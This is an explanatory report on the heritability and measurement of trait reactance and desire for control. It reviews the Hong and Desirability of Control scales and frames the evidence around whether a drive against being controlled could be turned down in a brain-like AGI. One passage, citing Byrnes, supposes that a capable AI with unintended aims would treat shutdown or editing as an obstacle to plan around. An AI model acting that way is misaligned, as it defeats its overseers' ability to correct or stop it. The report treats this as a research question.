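# Heritability and individual differences in trait reactance and desire for control

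## The question and the terms it uses

People react differently to being told what to do. Psychologists have studied this difference since the 1960s, mostly under the name of reactance, the urge to push back when someone limits one's freedom. For example, two colleagues, Ruth and Daniel, both usually go to lunch at half past twelve. Their manager then writes to the whole office that everyone must take lunch at that time. Daniel shrugs and goes to lunch as usual. Ruth is annoyed all morning and stays at her desk at half past twelve, even though she was already doing what the order requires.

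Ruth and Daniel may differ for several reasons. Ruth may have slept badly, in which case their reactions could be reversed next week. She may be someone who resents nearly every order, or she may not mind orders themselves but care a great deal about running her own day. Daniel may dislike the rule as much as she does but think that objecting never changes anything. Psychologists have a separate term for each of these possibilities. The question here is how far such differences are genetic, and whether they point to a dislike of being controlled that is built into the brain and that the designers of a future AI modelled on the brain could set low.

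### Reactance

State reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom that someone or something has threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. In the handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me*, Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026) trace the theory to two assumptions: people believe they are free to do certain things, and when they lose one of these freedoms or see it threatened, they often want it back.

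The process has four steps. First, the person must have a freedom, which means knowing about it and feeling able to use it. (A man who can't swim loses no freedom when the pool closes.) Second, something removes the freedom, as a ban does, or threatens it, as pressure and advice do. Even a favour can be a threat if the person feels pushed to return it. Third, the person feels reactance, which is stronger when the threat is more severe or the intent to persuade is more obvious. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American college students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People can also restore a freedom indirectly, by encouraging somebody else to do the forbidden thing, and they can relieve the discomfort by belittling whoever made the rule. When none of this works, they may stop feeling reactance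 and give up. So Daniel may be calm because he never felt any reactance, or because he gave up on rules like this one years ago.

An early experiment, reported in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968), comes close to the lunch rule. Female students at Duke University marked their opinions on 31-point scales, then learned that they would write short essays on five of the issues and that another student would choose the sides. Each then received a note, apparently from that student, choosing the side she already favoured for the first essay. In one group, the note politely said that its writer would prefer this side, if that was all right. In another, it began "I've decided", and the students expected such notes for all five essays. When asked for their real opinions again, the students with the polite note had moved an average of 1.4 points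 further towards their own side, while those with the order had moved 4.2 points away from it. Being told to argue for a view they held made them back away from it. The groups rated the other student almost equally likeable and competent, so dislike of her is a poor explanation.

Averages don't show how individuals like Daniel differ from the group, though. Of the students who got the order and expected more orders, 63% moved away from their original view, compared with 30% of those who got the polite note. The order clearly had an effect, but nobody could tell from these results which students were reactant. Some of the 63% would have moved away without the order, and how someone responds on a single afternoon could reflect a mood rather than a lasting tendency.

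Trait reactance is a person's lasting tendency to experience state reactance. Ruth has a lot of it if she also bristles at her doctor's advice and at signs telling her to keep off the grass, and did so ten years ago. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, the report of an online trial, lists items such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted". If the trait is real, it should predict who feels the state. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Soveri and colleagues in which participants read that COVID-19 vaccination was either mandatory or voluntary. The mandatory version produced more state reactance, but only among people who scored high on the trait. Other researchers doubt that reactance works as a personality trait.

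### Wanting control and believing one has it

Desire for control is "the level of motivation to control the events in one's life". Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper introduced a scale in 1979 to measure how people differ in it, and McCutcheon (2000) quotes their wording in *The Desirability of Control Scale*. A friend who always offers to drive and books the restaurant early probably scores high, but she may also obey every speed limit without complaint. A teenager who defies every instruction may have no wish to plan anything.

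Still, wanting control and resisting influence can go together. Burger (1987), in *Desire for Control and Conformity to a Perceived Norm*, had 71 undergraduates read an editorial proposing that college athletes should not have to meet academic requirements. Half the copies included survey figures showing that most students agreed. Among students who saw these figures, those low in desire for control agreed with the editorial far more than those high in it (average scores of 23.7 and 16.4, totalled across four questions). Without the figures, the two groups did not differ reliably. Burger suggested that students high in desire for control took the majority's opinion as pressure and reacted against it. This is plausible, but he inferred reactance from their answers and did not measure it directly.

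Locus of control is a belief about what causes the events in one's life. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of the psychologist Julian Rotter's 1966 account, people with an internal locus think their own behaviour determines what happens to them, and people with an external locus think events are generally outside their control. After failing an exam, for example, a student with an internal locus might blame her revision, while one with an external locus might blame bad luck. Perceived control is the related belief that one can influence one's own life, and researchers measure it with scales of mastery, sense of control or self-efficacy.

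Locus of control and perceived control are beliefs about control, which differ from the desire for it. A prisoner may badly want control and correctly believe that he has very little. In his chapter of *Perceived Control*, edited by Reich and Infurna (2017), Burger recalls that as a graduate student he found much research on beliefs about personal control but little on motives, because most researchers assumed that everyone strives for control. Rotter concluded that people who strongly believe they control their own destiny tend to resist subtle attempts to influence them, so an internal locus can look like a sign of the same disposition that Ruth showed at lunchtime. The beliefs also matter here because the twin and adoption studies discussed later in the report measured them.

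### Heritability

Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores on a questionnaire have a variance of 100, and 40 of this is associated with genetic differences, the heritability is 40%. This figure describes the population and does not mean that 40% of any one person's score is genetic.

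The figure can also change while everyone's genes stay the same. If people's circumstances became more alike and the other 60 units shrank to 30, heritability would rise to 40 out of 70, or 57%.

Something can be essential to a trait and still explain none of the differences in it between people. Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* uses the example of language. A child has to grow up in a family to learn to speak, but every child in a twin study grows up in one, so having a family doesn't predict which children speak better. The same holds for genes. Genes give nearly everybody two legs, and most differences in the number of legs come from accidents and surgery, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. A drive that all humans had at the same strength would likewise contribute nothing to a heritability estimate.

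Almost every trait shows some heritability. *The First Law of Behavior Genetics*, from the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, includes political attitudes and mobile phone use among the traits in which differences between people are associated with differences in their genes. It would be odd if reactance were an exception. People use heritability estimates for different purposes. *Heritability: Five Battles*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, separates two of these uses, guessing someone's adult traits from their family history and judging whether a change in parenting could plausibly alter those traits. The argument examined below instead moves from heritable differences between people to a conclusion about part of the brain's design.

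### Drives, rewards and brain-like AGI

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and a brain-like AGI is one built on the learning principles of the human brain. *Two Subsystems*, a post by Byrnes last revised in 2026, divides the brain into two parts. In his view, more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, begins life with random outputs and learns everything it knows. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has evolved wiring and sends the learning part signals about what is good and bad. (Byrnes acknowledges elsewhere that most evolutionary psychologists would probably dispute that the cortex starts from scratch.) A reward function is the part of a learning system that produces such signals, and so shapes the goals the system develops. An innate drive is a built-in term in the brain's reward function,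 like the one that makes eating pleasant to a hungry person. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, since a person has to learn what debt is, but in Byrnes's view even that goal grows out of innate drives combined with learned ideas. A brain-like AGI would need a reward function too, and its programmers would write it. *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, also by Byrnes, describes a slot in the source code where they can put whatever they want. If the human reward function contains a term that makes it unpleasant to be under someone else's control, programmers who understood that term could copy it, leave it out, or include it at a tenth of the strength. From here on, "innate setting" means the strength of one drive, considered as a quantity that someone could raise or lower by itself.

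### The argument under test

With these terms the argument fits into five premises.

1. The scales measure one stable disposition.
2. Differences in that disposition are substantially genetic.
3. The genetic differences act through the strength of an innate drive.
4. That strength can be changed without changing much else.
5. An AGI with the drive set low would resist human control less.

If all five premises hold, Ruth and Daniel are natural evidence about a setting that engineers could use. But an argument that needs all five is weaker than it looks. If each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three.

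The next three sections test premise 1 by examining the questionnaires for trait reactance, then desire for control and how distinct it is from the belief that one has control, and then how both traits vary with personality and age. A high score could in principle reflect a hot temper in one person and a love of planning in another. If so, there would be no single disposition to study genetically.

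Two sections cover Premise 2. The first covers twin and adoption estimates for locus of control and perceived control, and the second covers the genetic evidence that comes closest to measuring reactance and desire for control. The word "substantially" matters in this premise because many traits are at least slightly heritable. It also matters which trait a study measured, because a heritability estimate for a belief about control applies to the desire for control only if the two share much of their genetic basis.

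The section on whether a heritable difference reveals an adjustable setting covers premises 3 and 4 together. Genes could raise Ruth's score without affecting any drive against being controlled. They might make her quick to anger at everything, including orders, or so good at her job that she has learned from experience to trust her own plans over her manager's. Even if such a drive exists, turning it down might also change traits nobody wanted to lose, such as her readiness to tell the manager when he is wrong.

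The section on what designers of a brain-like AGI could do covers premise 5, which moves from people to machines. One difficulty is that an AGI might resist control without disliking orders. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable AI with an aim its programmers did not intend would treat possible shutdown or editing as another obstacle to plan around, much as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. On the other hand, programmers can write a reward function without copying anything from humans, so they might find a way to make an AGI accept control even if premises 1 to 4 are all false.

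## Trait reactance and the scales that measure it

Psychologists usually use a questionnaire to find out whether Ruth resents orders in general or was only tired when the lunch rule arrived. She rates how well statements such as "I resist the attempts of others to influence me" describe her, and they add up her ratings. Premise 1 concerns what these totals mean. *The factorial structure of the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale* (Waris et al., 2020) cites critics who think that reactance depends too much on context to be stable across situations. If they are right, Ruth might defy her manager but do whatever her swimming coach tells her.

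Researchers judge such questionnaires partly by their internal consistency and test-retest reliability. Internal consistency is how closely people's answers to different items are related. Researchers usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1, and conventionally treat .70 as acceptable. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A scale can have high internal consistency but low test-retest reliability. For example, people's answers to ten questions about today's headache would be closely related to each other, but would be almost useless for predicting their answers next month.

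### Three questionnaires

In 1983, Merz, working in Germany, published the first questionnaire made specifically for trait reactance, which had 18 items. *Psychological Reactance Scale Development and Test of Its Reliability and Validity* (Liu and Wang, 2019) gives the German version's internal consistency as .90 and the correlation between scores two to three weeks apart as .86. Researchers found that the English translation's items grouped differently from one sample to the next and that its reliability was too low, so it is now rarely used in research.

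E. T. Dowd, C. R. Milne and S. L. Wise developed the Therapeutic Reactance Scale for use in psychotherapy. Therapists set homework and challenge how clients think, and a client who feels pushed may argue or stop coming. Most earlier research on which clients do well in therapy had used demographics or general personality tests. Dowd, Milne and Wise thought a short test of reactance would help therapists plan treatment. They presented the scale at a conference in 1984 and published it in 1991.

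Marszalek (1998) lists all 28 items in *Measuring Psychological Reactance in a Group Setting*. Some are about authority ("I find that I often have to question authority"), and others are about enjoying arguments ("Nothing turns me on as much as a good argument"). One is about complaining when a restaurant serves a lukewarm dish. Marszalek had students answer true or false, so scores could range from 0 to 28. The students' average was 11.6.

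The scale's internal consistency was .84, but scores one to three weeks apart correlated at only .59, so the first set accounted for about 35% of the variance in the second. That is low for a trait that should last for years. Marszalek also tested stability by giving 94 students the scale either before or after a problem about surviving on a desert island, which some solved alone and others in groups. Average scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. This is consistent with a stable trait, but Marszalek calculated that the experiment had less than a 30% chance of detecting any of the effects being tested.

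Hong and Page revised an English translation of Merz's items and published a 14-item scale in 1989 after trying it on 257 students. People usually rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 14 to 70. Liu and Wang report an internal consistency of .79 and a two-week retest correlation of .89, far better than the figures for the Therapeutic Reactance Scale. In 1996, Hong and Faedda used data from 3,085 respondents to refine the scale and shorten it to 11 items. The Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, in one version or the other, is now among the most common measures of trait reactance.

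### One factor or several

Whether a single total score makes sense depends on how the items relate to one another. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which identifies a few underlying quantities, called factors, that would explain why answers to some items are correlated. For example, if pupils who are good at algebra also tend to be good at geometry, but are no better than anyone else at French, their marks suggest at least two factors.

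Hong and Page found four factors, which they named freedom of choice, conformity reactance, behavioural freedom, and reactance to advice and recommendations. Their statistical method forced these factors to be uncorrelated. Taken literally, this would mean that people who hate restrictions are no more likely than others to resent advice, and that a total score does not measure a general tendency towards reactance. Waris and colleagues note that psychologists rarely have grounds for this restriction. When Thomas, Donnell and Buboltz let the factors correlate in 2001, the four-factor model fitted better.

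In 2005, Shen and Dillard tested the 11-item version in three studies of persuasive health messages, with 188, 200 and 233 participants. They also found four factors, but a single broader factor could account for the correlations among them, so they thought researchers could reasonably use one total score.

Jonason and Herrera (2010), in *Trimming the fat reveals a one-factor construct of Hong's psychological reactance scale*, removed eight items from an 18-item version of the scale and found that one factor best described the remaining ten in a sample of 240 people. The short form then did reasonably well in a second sample of 266. People who scored high on it were less inclined to defer to authority and more inclined to be aggressive. The second sample is useful because the first result is partly circular, since removing items that fit one factor badly makes one factor fit better.

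Brown, Finney and France (2011) analysed the answers of 1,286 people and proposed a bifactor model as a compromise. In this model, one general factor influences every item, and narrower factors each influence a few items. For example, a person's answer to a question about advice depends on both their general reactance and their feelings about advice. The narrower factors may not be very interesting, since several researchers suspect that similar wording produced many of them. Two items about advice could correlate more strongly with each other than with the other items simply because both contain the word "advice".

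Later work mostly supports a dominant general factor. Yost and Finney (2018) found that a bifactor model fitted better than a one-factor model. But the choice of model hardly affected how reactance related to other traits, and the general factor was strong enough for them to treat the total score as measuring essentially one thing. Moreira and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion with 1,301 Portuguese adolescents, aged just under 15 on average, although they had to adjust their model after seeing the data to make it fit acceptably. A second sample of 327 adolescents also supported a bifactor model. However, De las Cuevas and colleagues (2014) found two factors among 354 psychiatric outpatients, one for thoughts and one for feelings.

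Waris and colleagues then compared 12 of these structures, first with 624 Finnish parents of young children and then with 518 people who answered a Facebook advertisement. Unlike most earlier researchers, they used methods suited to five-point answers. None of the structures fitted the parents' answers well. Six gave no usable solution; the bifactor models, for example, implied a negative variance, which is impossible. A shortened scale with one factor was the best of the generally poor options in both samples.

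The team also ran an analysis that assumed none of the 12 structures, and one factor was again enough. It accounted for 62% of the variation the items shared among the parents and 66% in the Facebook sample, but only 38% and 40% of all the variation in the answers. The rest includes variation specific to each item, along with the effects of carelessness and misunderstanding.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. In the first Finnish translation, "I resist the attempts of others to influence me" became something closer to "I am able to resist" them, and the item barely correlated with the others. Being able to resist is closer to confidence than to reactance. In another item, the first translation used a word closer to "comply" where the English has "submit", and this alone seems to have shifted the answers considerably. A person's score on a single item may therefore depend in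 good part on how it was translated.

### The same total from different answers

Equal scores can mean different things even when a scale has one dominant factor. Ruth has another colleague, Omar, who doesn't mind the lunch rule but greatly enjoyed telling the manager that it is badly drafted. Suppose both fill in the 14-item Hong scale. The statements quoted below come from *measuring psychological reactance*, an online note that copies the items from a paper by Jonason and Knowles.

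| Item | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" | 5 | 2 |
| "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted" | 5 | 2 |
| "I find contradicting others stimulating" | 1 | 5 |
| Wanting to do a thing because someone has prohibited it | 2 | 4 |
| The other ten items together | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 43 | 43 |

Ruth and Omar both score 43, Ruth because rules anger her and Omar because he enjoys contradicting people. A researcher who saw only their totals, including one studying their genes, would treat them as equally reactant.

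Such pairs would be very rare if the items correlated strongly, but they don't. *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation*, a 2023 paper on clutter, gives the internal consistency of the whole Hong scale as about .80 in two studies. If *k* items all correlate with each other at *r*, alpha works out as

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 11 items, an alpha of .80 needs an average correlation of only about .27, which means that the answer to one item accounts for roughly 7% of the variance in the answer to another. Adding up many weakly related answers can produce a very consistent total. (Waris and colleagues' method corrects for the coarseness of five-point answers and gives higher correlations, but even there the common factor accounts for less than half of the variation.)

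Scoring the subscales separately would distinguish Ruth from Omar in principle, but the 11 items are spread over four subscales, fewer than three each on average, and scales that short are unreliable. The clutter paper lists subscale alphas from an American sample of .63, .57, .53 and .48, all below the usual standard. Researchers who use the Hong scale therefore have to choose between a fairly reliable total that may mix different things and purer but unreliable subscores.

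Liu and Wang's own Chinese scale, written for students in Wuhan, shows how different the components of a reactance scale can be. They found six factors, including refutation (the tendency to argue against others) and emphasis on freedom. These two correlated at only .06 among 459 students. In a separate group of 479 students, trait anger correlated at .48 with resistance to influence and .32 with refutation, but at .05 with emphasis on freedom. Yet the total score had an internal consistency of .84, and scores six weeks apart correlated at .86. Both figures are good by the usual standards, but they can't establish that a scale measures one disposition. Liu and Wang did set out to cover several aspects of reactance, so their items are probably more diverse than the Hong items.

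If all the scales measured the same thing, people's scores on them should also agree closely. Waris and colleagues collected correlations of .50 to .58 between the Therapeutic Reactance Scale and the English version of Merz's scale, below the minimum of .70 they would want. The evidence for the Hong scale conflicts. Moreira and colleagues estimated a relationship of .89 with the Therapeutic Reactance Scale after correcting for measurement error, but the model that produced this estimate fitted badly, and the uncorrected correlation in their smaller sample was .50.

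The susceptibility to influence items in the Therapeutic Reactance Scale may explain some of the gap. Inman, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Therapeutic reactance in adolescents*, gave the scale to 1,344 adolescents and found four factors. Three correlated with the Hong scale, but susceptibility to influence did not, and the researchers suggested that practitioners might leave its items out. This makes sense because the scale includes statements such as "I usually go along with others' advice", which someone might reject because they think most advice is bad, without feeling threatened by it.

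### Do the scores predict what people do?

A questionnaire that mixes several tendencies could still predict behaviour well, just as a bank can predict defaults from a credit score without assuming that creditworthiness is a single trait.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of health messages. In Shen and Dillard's three studies, scores on the Hong scale were related to how much people felt the messages threatened their freedom, and to their attitudes and intentions afterwards. This fits the finding described earlier that only people high in trait reactance reacted more to mandatory than to voluntary vaccination. In a large multinational survey, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) also found that more reactant people were more opposed to vaccines.

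A more recent study of COVID-19 vaccination and compliance with other public health measures complicates this (Aguirre-Camacho, Forland and colleagues, 2024). People low in reactance reported fairly high compliance whatever else they believed. Among people high in reactance, compliance depended on how dangerous they thought the virus was, how far they trusted the government and how much they cared about others. So a reactant person who is frightened of a disease may well take the vaccine.

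In all of these studies, people reported their own reactance and then reported their own attitudes, intentions or compliance. Some of the agreement may come from how people like to describe themselves. Evidence about outcomes beyond attitudes is thinner. Mallon (1992), in *A scale for assessing psychological reactance proneness*, developed a rival questionnaire with excellent reliability and tested it alongside the Hong scale and the Therapeutic Reactance Scale. All three related less strongly to problem behaviours than Mallon had expected. Marszalek describes some more encouraging results. Among smokers trying to quit, those high on the Therapeutic Reactance Scale did best when doctors gave little negative advice, while those low on it did best with plenty of advice of any kind. The scale was also one of the two best predictors of whether men entering treatment for domestic abuse would complete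 it. (Another of the studies Marszalek cites linked reactance to nail biting, spitting and giggling, which is harder to interpret.)

The strongest evidence for trait reactance seems to come from psychotherapy. If the trait is real, reactant clients should do worse with directive therapists, who set the agenda and tell clients what to change, than with nondirective ones, who mostly listen and leave the choices to the client. Karno and Longabaugh (2005), in *Less Directiveness by Therapists Improves Drinking Outcomes of Reactant Clients*, used ratings of videotaped sessions to score the reactance of 141 clients with alcoholism and the directiveness of their therapists. Among clients with medium or high reactance, more directiveness was associated with worse drinking outcomes over the year after treatment. It made no difference for clients with low reactance.

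Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018), in *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients in a meta-analysis. Highly reactant patients did better with less directive therapists, and patients low in reactance did better with more directive ones, though this second pattern was weaker. A good match between patient and therapist improved outcomes by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with a poor one (*d* = .79), which is an unusually large effect for psychotherapy research. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average well-matched patient did better than nearly four in five badly matched patients.

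This is much weaker evidence for the questionnaires, because most of the studies did not use them. An earlier meta-analysis, *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011), pooled 12 studies and found a very similar effect (*d* = .82). Its table of studies lists neither the Hong scale nor the Therapeutic Reactance Scale. Three studies used the MMPI, a broad questionnaire about personality and mental disorder, and two used measures of anger. Two others counted every patient with borderline personality disorder as highly resistant. Beutler and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of the trait and that the existing measures correlate weakly or inconsistently with each other.

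The effect may also be smaller than the headline figure. Individual estimates in the 2011 analysis varied widely around the average, from .14 to 1.40. More than half of the patients came from papers by Karno and Longabaugh connected with one alcohol treatment trial, Project MATCH, and Beutler was an author of five of the other studies. The 2018 version added only about a hundred patients to the earlier total, so it probably rests largely on the same evidence. When observers rate a client's reactance from therapy sessions, they may be seeing state reactance to a pushy therapist rather than a tendency the client brought to therapy.

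The practical advice is probably sound even if a therapist doesn't know whether a client's reactance is one trait or five. Beutler and colleagues describe Ray, a cocaine user whose lawyer had sent him to treatment and who sat in sullen silence through the first two sessions. His therapist suggested that he was not yet strong enough to face certain parts of his relationships, and encouraged him to avoid anything personal. Ray disliked being thought weak and began to open up.

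### One stable disposition?

Recent work has not settled what the trait scales measure. Researchers still use the Hong scale, but in different versions. *Psychosocial Determinants of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* (2023) reports an alpha of .84 for the 11-item form, while *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* (2024) uses four of its items. Much of the new work is on state reactance. A research group at LMU Munich describes a 35-item questionnaire with seven dimensions in *measuring psychological reactance in a changing world*, and planned a further study of 1,000 people for November 2024. With a better measure of the state, researchers could select trait items by whether they predict real reactions. Waris and colleagues recommend something similar, such as testing which items predict how heavy smokers respond when an employer bans smoking during working hours.

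The word "stable" in premise 1 has moderate support so far. Scores on the Hong scale stay quite consistent over a few weeks and those on the Therapeutic Reactance Scale do not, but a few weeks is a short time for a trait. Waris and colleagues also found that their Facebook volunteers scored substantially higher than the parents, who belonged to a research project that had been asking them for measurements for years. This may be because reactant people don't stay in such projects. If so, long-running studies, which are the best way to test stability, would tend to lose reactant participants.

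"One" is the bigger problem. The statistical evidence favours a single general factor in the Hong scale, and a researcher who wants one number per person can defend using the total. But a factor is a pattern in people's answers, and a pattern can have several causes. Suppose that a hot temper raises the answers to most of the items, love of argument raises some of the same ones, and a high value on independence raises others. All the items would then correlate positively, and an analysis could produce one general factor even though nothing in the brain corresponded to it. (The overlap between reactance and low agreeableness, which a later section covers, raises the same worry.)

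Premise 1 is therefore roughly true if it means only that people differ, fairly consistently over weeks, in how much they report resenting influence. The rest of the argument is a search for one drive behind the scores, so it requires more than this. If geneticists found that total scores on the Hong scale were 40% heritable, the genes could be affecting Ruth's anger or Omar's love of contradiction, and reducing one might not affect the other.

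## Desire for control and how it differs from believing one has control

Reactance questionnaires mostly measure how people feel and act when someone pressures them. Desire for control is broader, because people can want to run their own affairs even when nobody is interfering. For example, someone may plan a holiday in detail without resisting anyone. Premise 1 treats reactance and desire for control as signs of one stable disposition. But the usual questionnaire for desire for control might measure a separate wish, several wishes, or partly a belief about how much control people already have.

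### The Desirability of Control Scale

Burger and Cooper's Desirability of Control Scale has 20 statements, such as "I enjoy making my own decisions". In *Antecedents of the Attitudes Toward Singlehood Among Young Adults*, a survey of people in Malaysia, Japan and India, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how well each statement applied to them. The researchers reversed the scores for five statements before adding up the ratings, because agreeing with a statement like "Others usually know what is best for me" indicates a low desire for control. Totals can range from 20 to 140.

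A person who gave the middle answer every time would score 80, but few people score that low. McCutcheon gives the average for Burger and Cooper's original 453 students as 100.5, with a standard deviation of 11.8. If their scores followed a bell curve, only about one student in 24 scored below 80. In his conformity experiments, Burger divided students into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. The students in the low-scoring half probably wanted a fair amount of control too, though less than their classmates did.

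The scale is reasonably reliable. Burger and Cooper found an internal consistency of about .80 and a correlation of .75 between scores six weeks apart. Two decades later, McCutcheon found internal consistencies of .78 and .76 in two groups of adults around Orlando. *Measuring the Desire for Control* (De Miguel Calvo, Martín Sanz and colleagues, 2013) reports an internal consistency of .74 for a translation given to 1,999 people in Spain, and a retest correlation of .71 in a separate group of 111. Answers to five of the items clustered at the top of the range, so those items can't distinguish people who want a lot of control from people who want even more.

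As with the Hong scale, the total can be consistent even though the items are only weakly related. By the formula in the previous section, 20 items with an average correlation of only about .17 have an alpha of .80. The items are varied: one is about preferring to lead, and another is about driving in a way that protects you from other people's mistakes. McCutcheon found that the driving item was almost uncorrelated with the rest of the scale in one group (−.04) and only weakly correlated with it in the other (.14).

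Researchers also disagree about how many factors the scale contains. Burger and Cooper's original analysis produced five. *To Accept One's Fate or Be Its Master*, a study of culture and workplace choice, tested this structure on 298 American, German and Japanese students and reports a moderately good fit. That description is generous, because the main fit index was .75 and the usual minimum is .90. De Miguel Calvo and colleagues found four factors, which they called forecast (planning ahead), autonomy, power and influence, and reactance, and their model fitted better (.93). *Three dimensions of desirability of control* (2019) reports three factors, which differed in how they related to people's psychological and physical well-being.

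The Spanish factors make it hard to treat desire for control as a single disposition. Wanting to run one's own life and wanting to influence other people both raise the total score, but a person might want only the first. And if reactance is one component of the desire for control scale, some of the overlap between the two traits comes from the choice of items. For example, the desire for control item "I try to avoid situations where someone else tells me what to do" would fit easily into the Hong reactance scale.

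Still, the total score reflects something other people can see. McCutcheon read Burger and Cooper's description of people high and low in desire for control to a class of teachers, who recruited 94 adults and nominated those who clearly fitted one description or the other. The 30 people they nominated as high averaged 109.5 on the scale, and the 15 they nominated as low averaged 90.5. The gap is large, but the teachers had left out everyone they were unsure about. A second class nominated people likely or unlikely to seek leadership in a group. These two groups averaged 104.3 and 98.7 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

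### Wanting control and believing one has it

How much control people want doesn't determine how much they think they have. The table describes four people in the office with the lunch rule. Daniel's entry is based on one of the possible explanations for his calm, that he dislikes the rule and stopped objecting to such things years ago.

| | Believes he or she has control | Believes he or she has little control |
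|---|---|---|
| Wants control | Ruth chooses her own projects and expects the manager to give way if she objects. | Daniel would love to set his own hours but thinks that objecting never changes anything. |
| Doesn't much want control | Helen is sure she could take over the rota if she asked, and is glad that somebody else does it. | Tom thinks that management decides everything, and this suits him. |

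When the order arrives, Daniel and Tom both go to lunch at half past twelve. But if the manager started asking for suggestions and acting on them, Daniel would probably offer several and Tom would offer none.

Rotter's locus of control scale measures the columns of this table. *Behavioral Research*, a guide to measures from the US National Cancer Institute, describes it as 29 pairs of statements. Respondents choose the statement in each pair that is closer to their own view. One pair contrasts "I have often found that what is going to happen will happen" with a statement that trusting fate has turned out worse for the respondent than making a definite decision. Six of the pairs only disguise the test's purpose. The score is the number of external choices among the other 23, so a high score means an external locus. Daniel and Tom would probably both choose the statement about what is going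 to happen, and a researcher couldn't tell from this that Daniel minds and Tom doesn't.

Scales of perceived control have the same limitation. *Dimensions of control and their relation to disordered eating behaviours* used both the Desirability of Control Scale and a mastery scale. A typical mastery item is "I can do about anything I really set my mind to". Daniel would disagree with this but agree that he tries to avoid being told what to do.

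The questionnaires don't perfectly separate the motive from the belief. One item in the Desirability of Control Scale is about whether respondents consider themselves more capable than others of handling situations, which is a belief about ability. Daniel would probably score a few points lower on items like this, even if he wanted control as much as Ruth does.

### How closely the scores agree

Burger expected people who want control to be somewhat more likely to believe that they have it. They might interpret events in ways that satisfy that wish, and people who find they can control things might come to value control. When he gave a large group of undergraduates his scale and Rotter's, the correlation was only −.19, negative because high scores on Rotter's scale mean an external locus of control. Each score accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the other. *The Desirability of Control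 Scale DC* (2024), a Hebrew guide to the questionnaire, cites this result as evidence that the two scales measure different concepts. It also reports a correlation of .11 between Burger's scale and a test of people's tendency to give answers that make them look good, so high scorers are probably not just presenting themselves well.

Other researchers who used Rotter's scale found correlations of −.11 and −.29. Gebhardt and Brosschot (2002), who studied a Dutch version of the Desirability of Control Scale in three samples, found a correlation of .08, close to zero and opposite in sign.

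The link is stronger with some other measures of belief. Levenson's questionnaire has separate scales for the belief that one's own actions determine what happens, the belief that powerful people do, and the belief that chance does. In four studies, desire for control correlated between .32 and .48 with the first scale, and the Dutch figure was .41. A fifth study found −.20, which is hard to explain. Most of the evidence suggests a moderate relationship.

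Measurement error lowers such correlations. If both questionnaires had a reliability of .80, a correlation of .46 would become about .58 after correction, and desire for control and belief in having it would still share only about a third of their variance.

An experiment Burger published in 1986 suggests how desire for control can affect the belief that one has it. Students guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, and Burger arranged for everyone to be right 15 times. Some had most of their successes early and others had most of them late. He then asked how many of the next 100 tosses they would guess correctly. Among students whose successes came early, those low in desire for control said about 50, as chance would predict, and those high in it said about 60. Among students whose successes came late, the high group expected to get only 42 right, compared with 47 for the low group. Students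 who wanted control seem to have paid more attention to early signs of whether they had it, even when the signs were meaningless, rather than simply assuming that they did.

Zuckerman and colleagues found something similar in 2004 when they separated realistic beliefs about control from unrealistic ones. Desire for control correlated at .47 with realistic beliefs, such as that one can start and keep friendships, but at only .18 with unrealistic beliefs, such as that anyone who tries can become a world-class scholar.

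The evidence connecting desire for control to trait reactance is less direct. It consists mainly of the reactance factor in the Spanish version, the similar wording of some items, and Burger's work on conformity. Researchers have also linked scores on the Hong scale to locus of control, anger and depression. These findings don't establish that reactance, desire for control and an internal locus all go together, because two correlations don't determine a third. If reactance correlated at .50 with desire for control, and desire for control at .20 with an internal locus, the correlation between reactance and an internal locus could be anything from −.75 to .95.

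The same difficulty affects the genetic evidence, because the available twin and adoption studies measured beliefs about control. Suppose such a belief is 40% heritable and shares 20% of its variance with the desire for control. All of the genetic variance could lie in the 80% that the two don't share. A study of the belief would then have found genetic influences on whether Daniel thinks objecting is worthwhile, but none on how much he wants to set his own hours. Using a study of desire for control as evidence about belief would be just as risky, because Daniel's belief could change within months if he moved to a company where managers listened, without any change in his desire for control.

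Researchers who measure only the desire for control or only the belief that one has it can also miss effects that depend on both. In a survey of Florida adults, Sprott, Brumbaugh and Miyazaki (2001) found that people high in desire for control spent more on the state lottery, but only if they also had an internal locus of control. Someone who wants control but thinks luck decides everything has less reason to believe he can choose the winning numbers.

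### Going along with a group

Behaviour shows better than questionnaires whether wanting control involves resisting influence. Some of the behaviour associated with desire for control has nothing to do with resistance. For example, when researchers needed a drop of blood, people high in desire for control were more likely than those low in it to choose to prick their own finger rather than let the experimenter do it, even though nobody had given them an order to resist.

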